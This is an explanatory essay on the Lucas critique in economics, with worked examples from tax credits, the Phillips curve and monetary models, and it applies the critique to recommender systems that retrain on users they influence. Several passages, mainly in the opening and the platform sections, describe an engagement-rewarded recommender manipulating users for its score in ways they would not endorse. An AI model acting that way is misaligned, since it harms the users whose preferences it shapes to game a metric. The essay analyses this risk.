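# The Lucas critique and machine-learning systems that change the people they learn from

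## What is the Lucas critique, and why does it apply to systems that learn from their users?

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts, songs or products to show each user, and in what order. It works in a loop. The system scores the available items and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the feed. The user watches some of them, skips others and at some point closes the app. The platform records this behavior and trains the system on it, and the retrained system ranks the next batch.

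The records therefore come from people who were reacting to an earlier version of the system, which makes it hard to predict from them what a different version would do. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, identified the same problem in the models that governments used to choose their tax and monetary policies. People in the historical data behaved as they did partly because of the policies then in force. They would behave differently under other policies, so a model fitted to the old data could not show what a new policy would do. This argument is called the Lucas critique. The usual remedy is to model how people would respond to a policy that nobody has tried yet. Such a model helps a government forecast. For a recommender, which is scored on what its users do, the same model might remove any reason to manipulate them (to influence them, for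 the sake of the score, in ways they would not endorse), or it might show the recommender how to manipulate them.

A campaign on a large short-video platform shows how this feedback loop can surprise the platform's operators. To reduce late-night scrolling, the platform raised the ranking scores of short clips in which celebrities urged viewers to get some rest. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and that the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. They think the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched, so it had very little data on their interest in them. The campaign gave it that data, and after later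 updates it recommended more celebrity videos. Random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign caused the rise, but the explanation is less certain because it relies on patterns in the platform's logs, such as a shift in what the feeds contained.

### Terms from two fields

Economists and machine-learning researchers can both use the word "policy" to mean a rule that maps observations to actions. A central bank's policy might be to raise interest rates by a set amount whenever inflation passes a target. A platform's policy is its ranking rule, which turns a user's history into an ordered list of items. A single rate rise is an action the policy produced, not the policy itself, and much of Lucas's argument depends on this distinction.

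A reduced-form model, such as a regression of watch time on the hour of the day, describes statistical relations in past data without explaining the choices that produced them. A structural model describes the preferences, beliefs and constraints behind behaviour, and is meant to stay valid when the policy changes. An example is a model of viewers who weigh one more clip against an hour's sleep. Something is policy-invariant if it does not change when the policy does. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, traces these notions to the Cowles Commission, a research group based at the University of Chicago from 1939 to 1955. The phrase "deep structural parameter" came later, in the 1970s. Deep parameters are the quantities that generate a behavioural relation, typically tastes and technology, rather than the slope of that relation, and they are assumed to be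 policy-invariant.

Engagement means measurable activity such as clicks, watch time and return visits, which platforms commonly use as a stand-in for what people value. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. A myopic system trains only on the immediate result of each action, such as whether the user clicked on an item.

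A myopic recommender can still change its users, even though its training ignores the later effects. Many recommenders use equations that do not include such effects at all. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives two well-known examples. Matrix factorization fills in a large table of users' ratings of items and assumes that the ratings do not change over time. A contextual bandit picks an item, observes the user's rating and treats that rating as a noisy function of a fixed list of tastes. If the recommendations shift those tastes, the algorithm is changing what it is trying to estimate.

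### Lucas's general argument

Lucas began with the procedure that nearly all quantitative policy advice followed at the time. Call the state of the economy in period t (output, employment, prices) y(t). Call the outside forces acting on it, among them the government's policy choices, x(t), and let e(t) stand for random shocks. Then the economy moves according to

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

The economist chooses the form of F in advance and estimates θ, a list of numbers, from historical data. One entry in θ might be the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. To compare policies, the economist writes down a future path of x for each one and uses the equation to calculate what happens to y. The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same when x changes.

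F is built out of decision rules, which describe how much households spend, how much firms invest, and how sellers set their prices. Each rule is somebody's best response to their situation, including what they expect in the future. How much a household saves, for example, depends on the income and taxes it expects later. If the government starts to set taxes in a new way and the household notices, its expectations change, so its saving rule changes, and so does θ. Holding θ fixed therefore assumes that people's forecasts of x stay the same when the behaviour of x changes. Lucas called this assumption extreme and thought the simulations were meaningless without it.

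His alternative treats policy as a rule with parameters λ, where η(t) is a random disturbance:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

A change of policy is now a change in λ. It alters the path of x, which the old procedure captured, and θ, which the old procedure left out. The economist now has to estimate the function θ(λ) rather than the numbers θ, and data from one policy regime show only a single point on that function. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026), a survey of attempts to estimate two of the central numbers in monetary economics, also concludes that data from one regime can never establish that a parameter is policy-invariant.

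Lucas allowed that θ(λ) might not always be knowable. If a government announces a new rule and people understand it, economists have some hope of working out how people will respond. If it instead makes a series of unexplained decisions, people will learn what it is doing only gradually, and economists will be unable to predict how θ changes. To model what people believe under an announced rule, economists mostly assumed rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts match the true probabilities the economy generates.

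### Why good forecasts are no defence

The large econometric models of the early 1970s were good at predicting the next few quarters. Lucas acknowledged this and expected them to improve. In the textbook framework, that record ought to count in their favour. If the parameters θ are fixed and the shocks are small, both short-term forecasts and long-term simulations of a new policy will be accurate.

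But forecasters did not behave as though θ were fixed. They mostly ignored data from before 1947, although with a fixed θ more data can only help. They kept re-estimating their equations. When an equation had missed in the same direction for several quarters, they shifted its intercept to close the gap. Lucas had no quarrel with any of this as forecasting. It is what a sensible person does when θ drifts, and he borrowed a description of such drift from the economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott:

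θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ζ(t+1)

Here ζ is a random step. θ moves by only one small step in a quarter, so a forecaster who keeps adjusting will do well. Over thirty years the steps add up, with no limit on how far θ can drift, and the variance of the simulated economy's long-run behaviour is infinite. A model can therefore have an excellent short-run forecasting record even when its long-run simulations are worthless.

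Lucas argued that θ can change suddenly, although some economists had hoped they could assume it changes slowly. For example, when a government imposes an income-tax surcharge that it says is temporary, households' after-tax income falls but they keep their spending fairly steady, so the share of it they spend rises at once.

Testing on old data cannot solve this problem. Vansteenberghe cites a demonstration by Thomas Sargent, also from 1976, in which two reduced-form models have identical errors under the existing rule and differ only in which one stays accurate when the rule changes. Platforms face the same limit when they test a new ranking model on logs set aside from training, because those logs also come from users who were shown content under the old ranking rule.

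### Household spending and the investment tax credit

The simplest of Lucas's three examples concerns household spending. Milton Friedman had proposed that households spend a fixed share of their "permanent income", the steady flow worth as much as the income they expect to receive. Economists can't observe expectations, so they fitted spending to a weighted average of present and past incomes. John Muth showed that such an average is the best available forecast when income follows a particular random pattern. Suppose the government announces a permanent supplement of $100 a year. Households that believe the announcement immediately raise their spending by the full share of that $100. The fitted equation instead predicts a gradual rise, as it would for any unexpected change in income. With a discount factor of 0.95 and weights that are multiplied by 0.6 for each year into the past (illustrative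 values), it forecasts only 43% of the true rise in the first year. This error fades over time if the supplement stays at $100, but persists if the supplement keeps growing.

The example with the most striking numbers is the investment tax credit, a discount on new equipment that firms receive through the tax system. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how strongly such credits raise investment, assuming that each change in the credit was permanent. But a government that wants to smooth out recessions offers the credit temporarily, so that firms will hurry to buy before it ends.

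Let a unit of equipment cost 1 before the credit. With a credit of Ψ(t) the firm pays 1 − Ψ(t). Over the next year the unit brings in after-tax earnings R, and a fraction δ of it wears out. The remaining 1 − δ has a resale value, and that value depends on next year's credit, because nobody will pay more for used equipment than new equipment costs after the discount. If r is the cost of capital and E stands for the firm's expectation, firms invest up to the point where

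1 − Ψ(t) = [R + (1 − δ)(1 − EΨ(t+1))] / (1 + r)

Solving for R gives the earnings that make a unit of equipment just worth buying:

R = r + δ − [(1 + r)Ψ(t) − (1 − δ)EΨ(t+1)]

The stimulus, shown in square brackets, lowers the earnings a firm needs. Lucas's model assumes linear demand for the industry's product, so the desired stock of equipment rises in proportion to the stimulus. A credit today increases the stimulus, but one that firms expect next year reduces the stimulus, since that credit will lower the resale value of equipment bought now.

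Next comes the government's rule. Suppose the credit is always either zero or Ψ. If it is off this year, it comes on next year with probability q. If it is on, it stays on with probability p. In a year with the credit the stimulus is (1 + r)Ψ − (1 − δ)pΨ. In a year without it the stimulus is −(1 − δ)qΨ, a negative number, because firms hold off and wait for the discount. When the credit switches on, the stimulus therefore rises by

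Ψ × [1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)]

If firms never expect a credit but believe it will be permanent once it arrives, then q = 0 and p = 1, and the bracket reduces to r + δ. Hall and Jorgenson had implicitly assumed this case, and Lucas took r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15 from their work. A credit that is off for an average of five years and on for an average of one has q = 1/5 and p = 0.

| The rule firms believe in | q | p | 1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ) | Divided by r + δ |
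|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent once introduced | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Off for five years, on for one | 1/5 | 0 | 1.31 | about 4.5 |
| Frequent but always transitory | 1 | 0 | 1.99 | about 7 |

The firms are identical in all these rows, with the same machines, cost of capital and customers. Only the government's rule and the firms' knowledge of it differ. The coefficient that links the credit to investment therefore depends on the government's policy as well as on the firms. An economist who used the coefficient from the middle row to forecast the effect of a permanent credit would be wrong by a factor of 4.5.

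Lucas offered these figures as orders of magnitude. He assumed that firms reach their desired stock of equipment within a year, and expected a more realistic delay to lower the ratio somewhat. The figures also apply to a credit switching on in an economy already used to the rule, not to the rule's first introduction. To assess the actual American credit of 1962, he wrote, one would have to work out what rule companies thought the government was following, which might be impossible because the policy was so new.

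### The Phillips curve

The third example was the politically important one. In 1958 A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British data from 1861 to 1913, which showed wages rising faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow turned it into a relation between unemployment and inflation for the United States and called it a menu of choices. Vansteenberghe points out that they also warned in the same paper that policy might shift the curve. Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that there was no permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but the big econometric models kept implying that there was one.

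Lucas built a small model in which the data show a clear trade-off that no government can use. Sellers work in many separate markets, and each sees the price of her own product but not the general price level. If her price rises, demand for her product may have risen, which would make it profitable to produce more, or all prices may be rising, which would not. So she raises output by β times the gap between her price and her best guess at the general price level (all in logarithms).

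Before looking at her own market she expects the general level to be p̄, give or take a variance of σ². Prices in individual markets vary around the general level with variance τ². Her best guess after seeing her own price is a weighted average, with weight s on p̄ and 1 − s on the price she sees, where

s = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

The gap she responds to is then s times the difference between her price and p̄. Averaged over all the markets, with p for the actual general level,

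output − normal output = sβ(p − p̄)

Now let prices rise at an average rate π, with random ups and downs, and let everyone know it. The price level people expect is last year's plus π, which gives

output − normal output = sβ(inflation − π)

As long as π stays constant, an economist who plots output against inflation will find a stable upward line with slope sβ. But a policy that keeps inflation four points higher also raises π by four points. Inflation averages π whatever π is, so the lasting gain in output is zero, not the 4sβ the economist might infer from the line.

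The slope also changes. If the government makes demand more erratic, σ² rises, s falls, and sellers read less into any rise in their own prices. The usual statistical test of the period, which took the sum of the coefficients on present and past inflation as the long-run trade-off, also fails. If each year's inflation carries over a fraction ρ of the previous year's, the fitted coefficients are sβ and −sβρ. Their sum, sβ(1 − ρ), is positive, even though the true long-run gain is still zero.

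In this model, an unexpected burst of inflation raises output until people notice it. American inflation reached 12% in December 1974, and unemployment hit 9% a month later. In *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) argue that much of the success of Lucas's paper came from this coincidence, because readers could take the paper as an explanation of the 1970s as well as a rule for building models. Lucas had presented a first draft in April 1973, well before inflation peaked.

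### Forerunners, and Goodhart's law

Lucas wrote that almost everything in his essay was implicit in the work of Friedman, Muth and, much earlier, Frank Knight, and a footnote credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen. Marschak and Tinbergen had seen that a policy could change the structure of the economy but, as Goutsmedt and colleagues show, believed that it seldom would. Ragnar Frisch was more concerned about such changes, and in a 1938 memorandum on Tinbergen's work he separated "autonomous" relations, which survive a change elsewhere in the system, from relations that hold only while everything else stays the same. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explained the idea with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road will yield a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. A driver can use this relation, but it may fail as soon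 as any working part of the car changes. Haavelmo added that data analysis alone cannot identify the autonomous relations, because that also takes fruitful guesses about how the world works. Lucas's own contribution was to identify people's forecasts as the part that changes and to show how large the resulting errors could be.

Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart put forward in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it as a means of control. He had watched central banks target whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest link to national income, after which the link broke down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the law as a throwaway line that, unlike the Lucas critique, had no deeper analysis behind it. The law is also broader than Lucas's argument, which is specifically about people who revise their decisions.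 *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists four mechanisms, and the most basic needs no human response, because anyone who selects for high scores on a noisy measure also selects for noise. Lucas's argument is also less pessimistic because, as Steele (1999) notes in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, a model that already includes people's reactions to a policy can survive the policy change.

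### From the economy to the platform

The parts of Lucas's argument have fairly direct counterparts on a platform.

| In Lucas's economy | On a platform |
|---|---|
| Government or central bank | The company and its recommender |
| Policy rule, with parameters λ | Ranking rule, with its trained weights |
| Policy action x, such as a tax credit | The items a user sees |
| Households and firms | Users, and the creators who supply the items |
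| State of the economy y | Users' histories and current activity |
| Behavioural parameters θ | How readily users click, watch or return, given what they see |

Suppose a viewer would get enjoyment v from watching a gossip clip. She has learned that watching one brings m more of them into her feed, and each of those causes her irritation d. She watches if v is greater than m × d. Her tastes determine v and d, and the platform's ranking rule determines m. If the platform makes its feed less sensitive to single views, m falls and more people watch gossip, although nobody's taste has changed. A model trained on the old logs reflects the old m, just as the investment equation reflected the old tax rule.

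The critique applies here only if viewers notice m and act on it. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), which restates the critique for learned models that predict the effect of each action, makes this condition exact. If a rule affects what happens next only through the action it selects, a model that has correctly learned the effects of actions remains correct under any new rule, as long as it is given the new actions. A model that has learned the old rule and the response to it without separating the two predicts wrongly under a new one. So if users react only to the items in front of them, and not to the rule that put them there, a sufficiently good model of those reactions would carry over to a new ranking rule. The more users adapt to the rule itself, the more strongly the critique applies.

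Another difference is that a central bank makes one forecast for the whole economy, whereas a platform makes a separate prediction about each person. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) stress in *Performative Prediction* that these individual predictions change what people do. A platform can therefore run randomized experiments that no central bank could. This advantage is limited, because Luo and colleagues warn that the standard experiment measures users' immediate responses and misses what the recommender does after it has learned from them.

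Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". Announcing a policy is much harder for a platform than for a government. A government can write a tax rule into a statute, but a ranking rule may consist of a vast number of trained weights and changes every time the platform retrains, so the company would struggle to explain it to users even if it wanted to.

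Lucas's households also keep the same tastes; only their forecasts and decisions change. But what people watch and read can change what they want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes how hard it is to tell, when a system keeps retraining on its users' behaviour, whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to act in ways that raise its score. If tastes change with the ranking rule, they cannot serve as deep parameters.

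Lucas wrote for officials who wanted to know what a policy would do before they adopted it. For a platform, the function θ(λ) would show how users would behave under each ranking rule it might choose. A reinforcement-learning system rewarded for engagement would search that function for the rule that produces the most engagement, whether or not users would approve of how the rule produced it.

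## How did economists respond to the critique?

After Lucas's critique, economists had to predict behaviour under policy rules that nobody had tried. To do that, they had to assume that something would stay the same when the rule changed, and they responded in four main ways, each with a different assumption. Builders of rational-expectations models assume that tastes and technology stay the same. Users of vector autoregressions assume that the whole pattern of past behaviour does, and consider only policy changes for which this is believable. Users of semi-structural methods hold fixed either people's reactions to a given expected path of policy or the coefficients of a few equations. Microeconomists who model individual choices assume that people's tastes stay the same when their options change.

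### Solving again under a new rule

In his investment example, Lucas combined facts about firms with the government's rule to calculate how strongly a tax credit would raise investment. Rational-expectations econometrics does the same with estimated numbers. A pricing equation from Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, shows how. Firms find it costly to change their prices, so they set them partly by last month's price level p and partly by the money supply M that they expect from now on (both in logarithms):

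p(t) = αp(t−1) + (1 − α)(1 − αβ) × E[M(t) + αβM(t+1) + (αβ)²M(t+2) + …]

Here α measures how costly price changes are, β is the factor by which firms discount the next month's profits, and E stands for their expectation at the end of last month. The central bank's rule sets the growth of the money supply, g:

g(t) = μ + ρg(t−1) + a random shock

The number ρ says how much of one month's money growth carries over to the next. Firms that know the rule use ρ to forecast the money supply. Putting their forecasts into the pricing equation gives

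p(t) = constant + αp(t−1) + (1 − α)M(t−1) + c × g(t−1), where c = (1 − α)ρ / (1 − αβρ)

The formula for c is a cross-equation restriction because it links a coefficient in the firms' equation to a coefficient in the central bank's. An economist can estimate α from the first two terms, take β from the average real interest rate, estimate ρ from the record of money growth, and then calculate c from the formula. If the c that best fits the data is very different from the calculated one, something in the model is wrong.

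The restriction also allows predictions about new rules. Leeper and Zha set α at 0.9 and β at 0.997, so c is about 0.28 when ρ = 0.8. Suppose the central bank has always followed that rule and now considers ρ = 0.5. The economist puts 0.5 into the formula and gets c = 0.09, while a regression fitted to the old data would still use 0.28. The economist needs no data from the new rule because α and β describe the firms and the bank chooses ρ. Hansen and Sargent (1979), in *Formulating and Estimating Dynamic Linear Rational Expectations Models*, derived a convenient general formula for such restrictions.

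DSGE models apply this approach to a whole economy. They are dynamic because today's decisions depend on what people expect later, stochastic because random shocks hit the economy, and general-equilibrium because they solve for all the markets together. The textbook version has three equations:

output = expected output − (1/γ)(interest rate − expected inflation)

inflation = κ × output + β × expected inflation + cost shock

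interest rate = φ × inflation

The first equation describes households, which put off spending when real interest rates are high. The second describes firms, which raise prices faster when output is above normal. The third is the central bank's rule. The numbers γ, κ and β are the deep parameters, so they keep their values when φ changes.

This example uses the illustrative values 1/γ = 0.5 and κ = 0.4, with a one-point cost shock that lasts one quarter. Everything is back to normal the next quarter, so the expected terms are zero and inflation is 1/(1 + 0.2φ). With φ = 1.25, inflation rises by 0.8 points and output falls by 0.5. For a stricter bank with φ = 3, the economist solves the same equations again and finds that inflation rises by only 0.625 while output falls by 0.94.

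Researchers often begin by estimating how the economy responds to a surprise change in interest rates. They then build a model of households and firms that reproduces this response, and use it to predict the effects of other policy rules. McKay and Wolf (2023) note in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that this commits researchers to one particular model, which may be wrong. Whether a number like κ keeps its value when policy changes is a separate, empirical question.

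### Sims and vector autoregressions

Christopher Sims doubted that economists knew enough to estimate structural models. To separate supply from demand, they need something that shifts one but not the other. *Macroeconomics and Reality* (Sims, 1980) argued that even a frost in Brazil can shift both the supply of coffee and American demand for it. The frost damages the crop, and although it doesn't change American tastes, shoppers who read about it may stock up before the price rises. The weather in Brazil therefore belongs in the demand equation too.

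Rational expectations offers a solution, because a modeller can assume that the frost affects demand only through the best forecast of the price. Sims thought that expectations also caused problems this assumption could not solve. He imagined a firm that must hire one period ahead and whose demand fluctuates unpredictably around a fixed average. Its forecast never changes, so neither does its hiring, and its records don't show what it would do if it expected demand to grow. An economist can learn how people respond to expectations only if the expectations in the data varied enough.

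Economists who built the large models of the time avoided these difficulties by making long lists of assumptions. One model, from the Federal Reserve and MIT, treated more than 90 variables as determined outside the system, often because explaining them would have taken too much work. Sims called claims to have identified people's behaviour in this way "incredible".

He proposed the vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them:

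y(t) = B₁y(t−1) + B₂y(t−2) + … + Bₖy(t−k) + u(t)

Here y(t) is a list of variables such as output, prices and money, the B's are tables of coefficients, and u(t) is the part of y(t) that past values do not predict. The modeller must choose the variables and the number of lags, but needn't decide in advance which variables affect which.

Sims defended this reduced-form model against Lucas's critique by arguing that a structure is whatever stays fixed under a particular policy change, so a reduced form can qualify. A government taxing a product for the first time needs separate estimates of supply and demand. But if the tax has existed for years and has varied for unrelated reasons, a plain regression on past data will predict the effect of the next change. Sims conceded that anyone choosing between policy rules needs a model of expectations. But he thought that officials mostly compare policy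 paths for the coming quarters while pursuing the same goals as before, and that this usually works, even though Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had shown that it can go badly wrong (the problem of time inconsistency).

Leeper and Zha studied how far policy can move before old data stop being a useful guide to its effects. In their model, the money supply follows one of two regimes, with average growth of 3% or 13% a year. Firms see money growth but not the regime, and update their beliefs about the regime using Bayes' rule. A burst of extra money has a direct effect, which a VAR can capture, and a further effect if it leads firms to believe the regime has changed, which a VAR misses. The table gives both effects on output after four years, measured in standard deviations of the usual direct effect.

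| Extra money growth, in standard deviations of a normal monthly shock | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 a month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 8 a month for 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 1/3 a month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 2/3 a month for 48 months, with the regimes closer together | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The first two rows involve the same total stimulus. The small monthly push makes the VAR's forecast far worse than the huge burst does, because people gradually become convinced that policy has changed, and by the end they give the old regime a probability of only 4%. The huge burst convinces them almost at once, but they change their minds when it stops. During those first months the VAR would be badly wrong as well, so the result helps only a policymaker who looks two or more years ahead. In the last row the regimes have average money growth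 of 6.4% and 9.4%, closer to American experience, and people hardly change their beliefs.

Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effect stays well within two standard deviations of its usual size. People then have no reason to suspect a new regime, provided they firmly believed in the old one. The test can raise false alarms, as it would in the last row. Many of the changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers turned out to be modest.

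More ambitious policies can fail the test. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, worked out the interest rates that would best have stabilized American output and inflation in 2006 and 2007, given the data available at the end of 2005. To follow that path without people expecting it, the Federal Reserve would have had to surprise them by a large amount for several quarters in a row, and they would probably have caught on. The same reasoning suggests that a platform's old logs are a fair guide to the effects of a small, one-off change in ranking, but are less reliable for a series of updates that all push the same way.

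### Building a new rule out of old surprises

McKay and Wolf found a way to predict the effects of a new rule without knowing γ or κ, and it works in the three-equation example above. Suppose an economist has measured only the effects of two events, both while the central bank followed φ = 1.25. The first was the cost shock, which raised inflation by 0.8 and the interest rate by 1, and lowered output by 0.5. The second was a surprise decision by the bank to set the interest rate one point above what its rule prescribed. This lowered inflation by 0.16 and output by 0.4, and raised the interest rate by only 0.8 because the rule lowers the rate when inflation falls.

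Under the stricter rule the interest rate would be three times inflation. So the economist looks for a surprise of size s that, added to the cost shock, produces this ratio:

1 + 0.8s = 3 × (0.8 − 0.16s)

The answer is s = 1.09. A surprise of that size raises inflation by 0.625 and lowers output by 0.94, the same figures that came from solving the full model. Households and firms in this economy care about the interest rate they face, not whether a rule or a surprise produced it.

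One surprise is enough here because the cost shock lasts one quarter. If it lasted two, people's decisions in the first quarter would depend on the interest rate they expected in the second. The economist would then also need to know the effect of announcing today that the bank will depart from its rule next quarter. A second surprise next quarter would not work as a substitute, because nobody would have expected it when making today's decisions. Sims and Tao Zha had earlier used such repeated surprises, which left their method open to the Lucas critique. A full solution requires measuring the effect of an announcement separately for every future period in which policy matters.

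McKay and Wolf's result rests on two conditions. First, policy must affect people's decisions only through the interest rate path they expect. Many DSGE models satisfy this condition, but it fails in models where people also learn about the economy from what the government does, including Lucas's own theory of the Phillips curve, in which sellers try to work out what a price rise means. Second, the economy must be close to linear, so that a shock twice as large has twice the effect. The method therefore suits comparisons of how strongly a central bank reacts to ups and downs, but is much less suitable for changes such as a new inflation target, which shifts the economy's long-run position.

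Real data provide only a handful of the responses the method needs. McKay and Wolf asked how the economy would have responded to a shock to investment technology under each new rule. To approximate each rule as closely as possible, they combined two well-known series of American monetary surprises, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects. The combinations came close to most of the rules, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but could not reproduce a constant interest rate. It helped that the investment shock was fairly brief, because a more persistent one would require evidence on announcements about the distant future.

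The few available responses are also uncertain. Kitagawa and Martinalli simulated policymakers who treated the best estimates as the truth and others who averaged over the possible values. Averaging did better for at least 95% of the parameter values they tried. Treating the estimates as the truth made the median shortfall from the best possible policy almost eight times larger when policy worked through surprises, and three times larger when it worked through announcements.

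In *A Semi-structural Methodology for Policy Counterfactuals*, Beraja (2022) holds the equations' coefficients fixed without asking what preferences or technology lie behind them. In his main example, each equation has 12 unknown coefficients, on the expected, current and past values of three variables and on three shocks. Data from the old rule supply six conditions on them. The economist adds six more, for example that the interest rate does not appear in the pricing equation, and then solves the equations again under the new rule. A model with attentive firms can have the same coefficients as one with inattentive firms, in which case both give the same prediction and the economist doesn't have to choose between them.

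Much therefore depends on the six added conditions, and Keränen (2026) showed in *A Note on the Identification Step* that in Beraja's example they amount to only five. One condition excludes last quarter's interest rate from an equation and another excludes the surprise part of monetary policy. In this example both affect the economy only by shifting the central bank's current rate, so any equation that fits the data and excludes one also excludes the other. That leaves 11 conditions for 12 unknowns. Keränen compared models that fit the old data equally well and all imply that a demand shock raises output by 1.70. If the bank stops responding to output, the figure becomes 3.51 in Beraja's original model but 4.32 in another model that meets all his conditions. A seventh condition on each equation solves the problem. A simple calculation shows in advance whether the conditions are sufficient,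 and Beraja's theorem holds once it includes that check.

### Models of individual choice

Microeconomists can observe thousands of people making separate decisions, and many responded to Lucas by modelling those decisions directly. The best-known success is Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin's model of schooling and fertility for Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid families whose children attended school. They estimated the model using only the control group, whose families received no payments. In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, Rust (2014) says the model forecast reasonably accurately what happened to the families who were paid. He also cites a study in which structural models forecast the effect of a company's temporary early-retirement offer much better than reduced-form models did.

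A discrete-choice model describes how somebody picks one option from a list. Suppose a viewer's value for option j is v(j) plus a random part that the analyst cannot see. If the random parts follow a certain standard distribution, she picks j with probability

P(j) = exp(v(j)) / [the sum of exp(v(k)) over all options k]

Economists call this the logit model. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula a softmax, and recommender systems often use it to turn scores into predicted choices.

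In a hypothetical case, a video platform estimates from a viewer's history that a cooking video is worth 1.5 to her, minus 0.1 for every minute it lasts. Closing the app is worth 0. A ten-minute cooking lesson is then worth 0.5, and she watches it with probability 62%. The platform now considers adding a two-minute version, which no viewer has seen before and which would be worth 1.3 to her. The model predicts that she will pick the short version 58% of the time and the long one 26%, and close the app 16% of the time, down from 38%. The prediction assumes that her tastes for cooking and for short videos stay the same when the list changes. Even Sims accepted, in a footnote, that this type of demand model, developed by Daniel McFadden, could be structural when the policy adds or removes options.

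The logit formula also assumes that a new option takes viewers from all the others in proportion to their current shares. That is implausible here, because a short cooking video will mostly take viewers from the long one. The model therefore probably overstates how many people the new video would keep from closing the app. Richer models let similar options compete more closely, but they have more parameters to estimate.

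The viewer in this example reacts only to the videos in front of her, while the gossip viewer described earlier also thinks about her future feed. In a logit model, the gossip viewer's value of watching a clip is v − m × d, where v is her enjoyment of the clip, m is the number of further clips it brings, and d is her irritation at each of those. With v = 1, m = 2 and d = 0.3, the value is 0.4 and she watches 60% of the time. If a new ranking rule halves m, the value rises to 0.7 and she watches 67% of the time. A model that ignored her expectations would still predict 60%.

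To make the better prediction, the platform has to know v and d separately, but it can learn only their combined value of 0.4 from logs of a single ranking rule. A viewer with v = 0.6 and d = 0.1 would have behaved the same way under the old rule but would watch only 62% of the time under the new one. This is Sims's problem of the firm whose expectations never varied. The platform can solve it by running two ranking rules on randomly chosen groups for long enough that users notice the difference.

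## Did the structural models stay valid when policy changed?

Economists could test the Lucas critique when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, changed its rule for setting interest rates. John Taylor estimated that the Fed set rates 0.81 points higher for each extra point of inflation from 1960 to 1979, and 1.53 points higher from 1987 to 1997. Many economists date the change to 1979, when Paul Volcker became chairman. If Lucas was right, reduced-form models fitted to the earlier period should have failed in the later one, while the deep parameters of a structural model should have kept their values. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) remarked that economists had made relatively little effort to test the critique. In the tests they did run, reduced-form models often looked stable while deep parameters changed.

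### Why the reduced-form models looked stable

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, looked for an explanation by simulating economies and measuring how far a reduced-form model shifted when the central bank's rule changed. People in these economies know the rule and base their decisions partly on forecasts, so the critique holds by construction.

In the simplest version, one coefficient of the reduced-form model links output in one period to output in the period before. The table gives its value, calculated from Rudebusch's formula, under two interest-rate rules. Under the lenient rule, the central bank raises the interest rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation and 0.5 points for each point of output. Under the strict rule, it raises the rate by 2.5 and 1 points respectively.

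| How far decisions depend on forecasts | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A little | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| A lot | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Almost entirely | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Rudebusch thought the last row implausible for the United States. In the two rows above it, the coefficient moves by 0.08 at most.

His main experiment used a more realistic quarterly model, with most of its numbers estimated from American data. He simulated 30 years under an estimate of the Federal Reserve's earlier rule and 30 years under the later one. Then he fitted a reduced-form model to each half and applied a Chow test, which checks whether the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. He did this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules. At the usual threshold, the test finds a change in 5% of samples when nothing has changed. The rule had changed in these simulations,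 yet the median rate at which the test found a change was 6% and the highest was 15.8%. The result depended on how strongly spending responds to interest rates. If that response doubles in the simple version, the drop in the table's last row grows from 0.28 to 0.42.

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, had simulated an economy in which the critique mattered a good deal, but the usual test for it could not detect it in small samples. If so, the failure to find a break in real data is poor evidence that there was none. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's economy did not behave much like the real one, and that Lindé had tested very simple equations for consumption and money demand that no longer interested researchers. Rudebusch accepted that his own test might also lack power, so he measured the size of the shifts as well and found that they were small. That finding depends on his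 model of the economy but not on a statistical test.

He also had to alter the history he was simulating, raising the early figure from 0.81 to 1.1 and the later one from 1.53 to 2.1 to preserve the gap. A bank that raises interest rates by less than one point for each point of inflation lets the real interest rate fall as inflation rises, and his method cannot handle the unstable economy that results. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) keeps the weak early response, using a model in which that response allows the economy more than one possible path, so swings in expectations can be self-fulfilling. When the bank becomes stricter, the size of the random errors in the reduced-form model changes along with its coefficients, but a standard Chow test assumes that the errors stay the same size. When the test allowed for this change, the simulations showed that the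 critique did matter.

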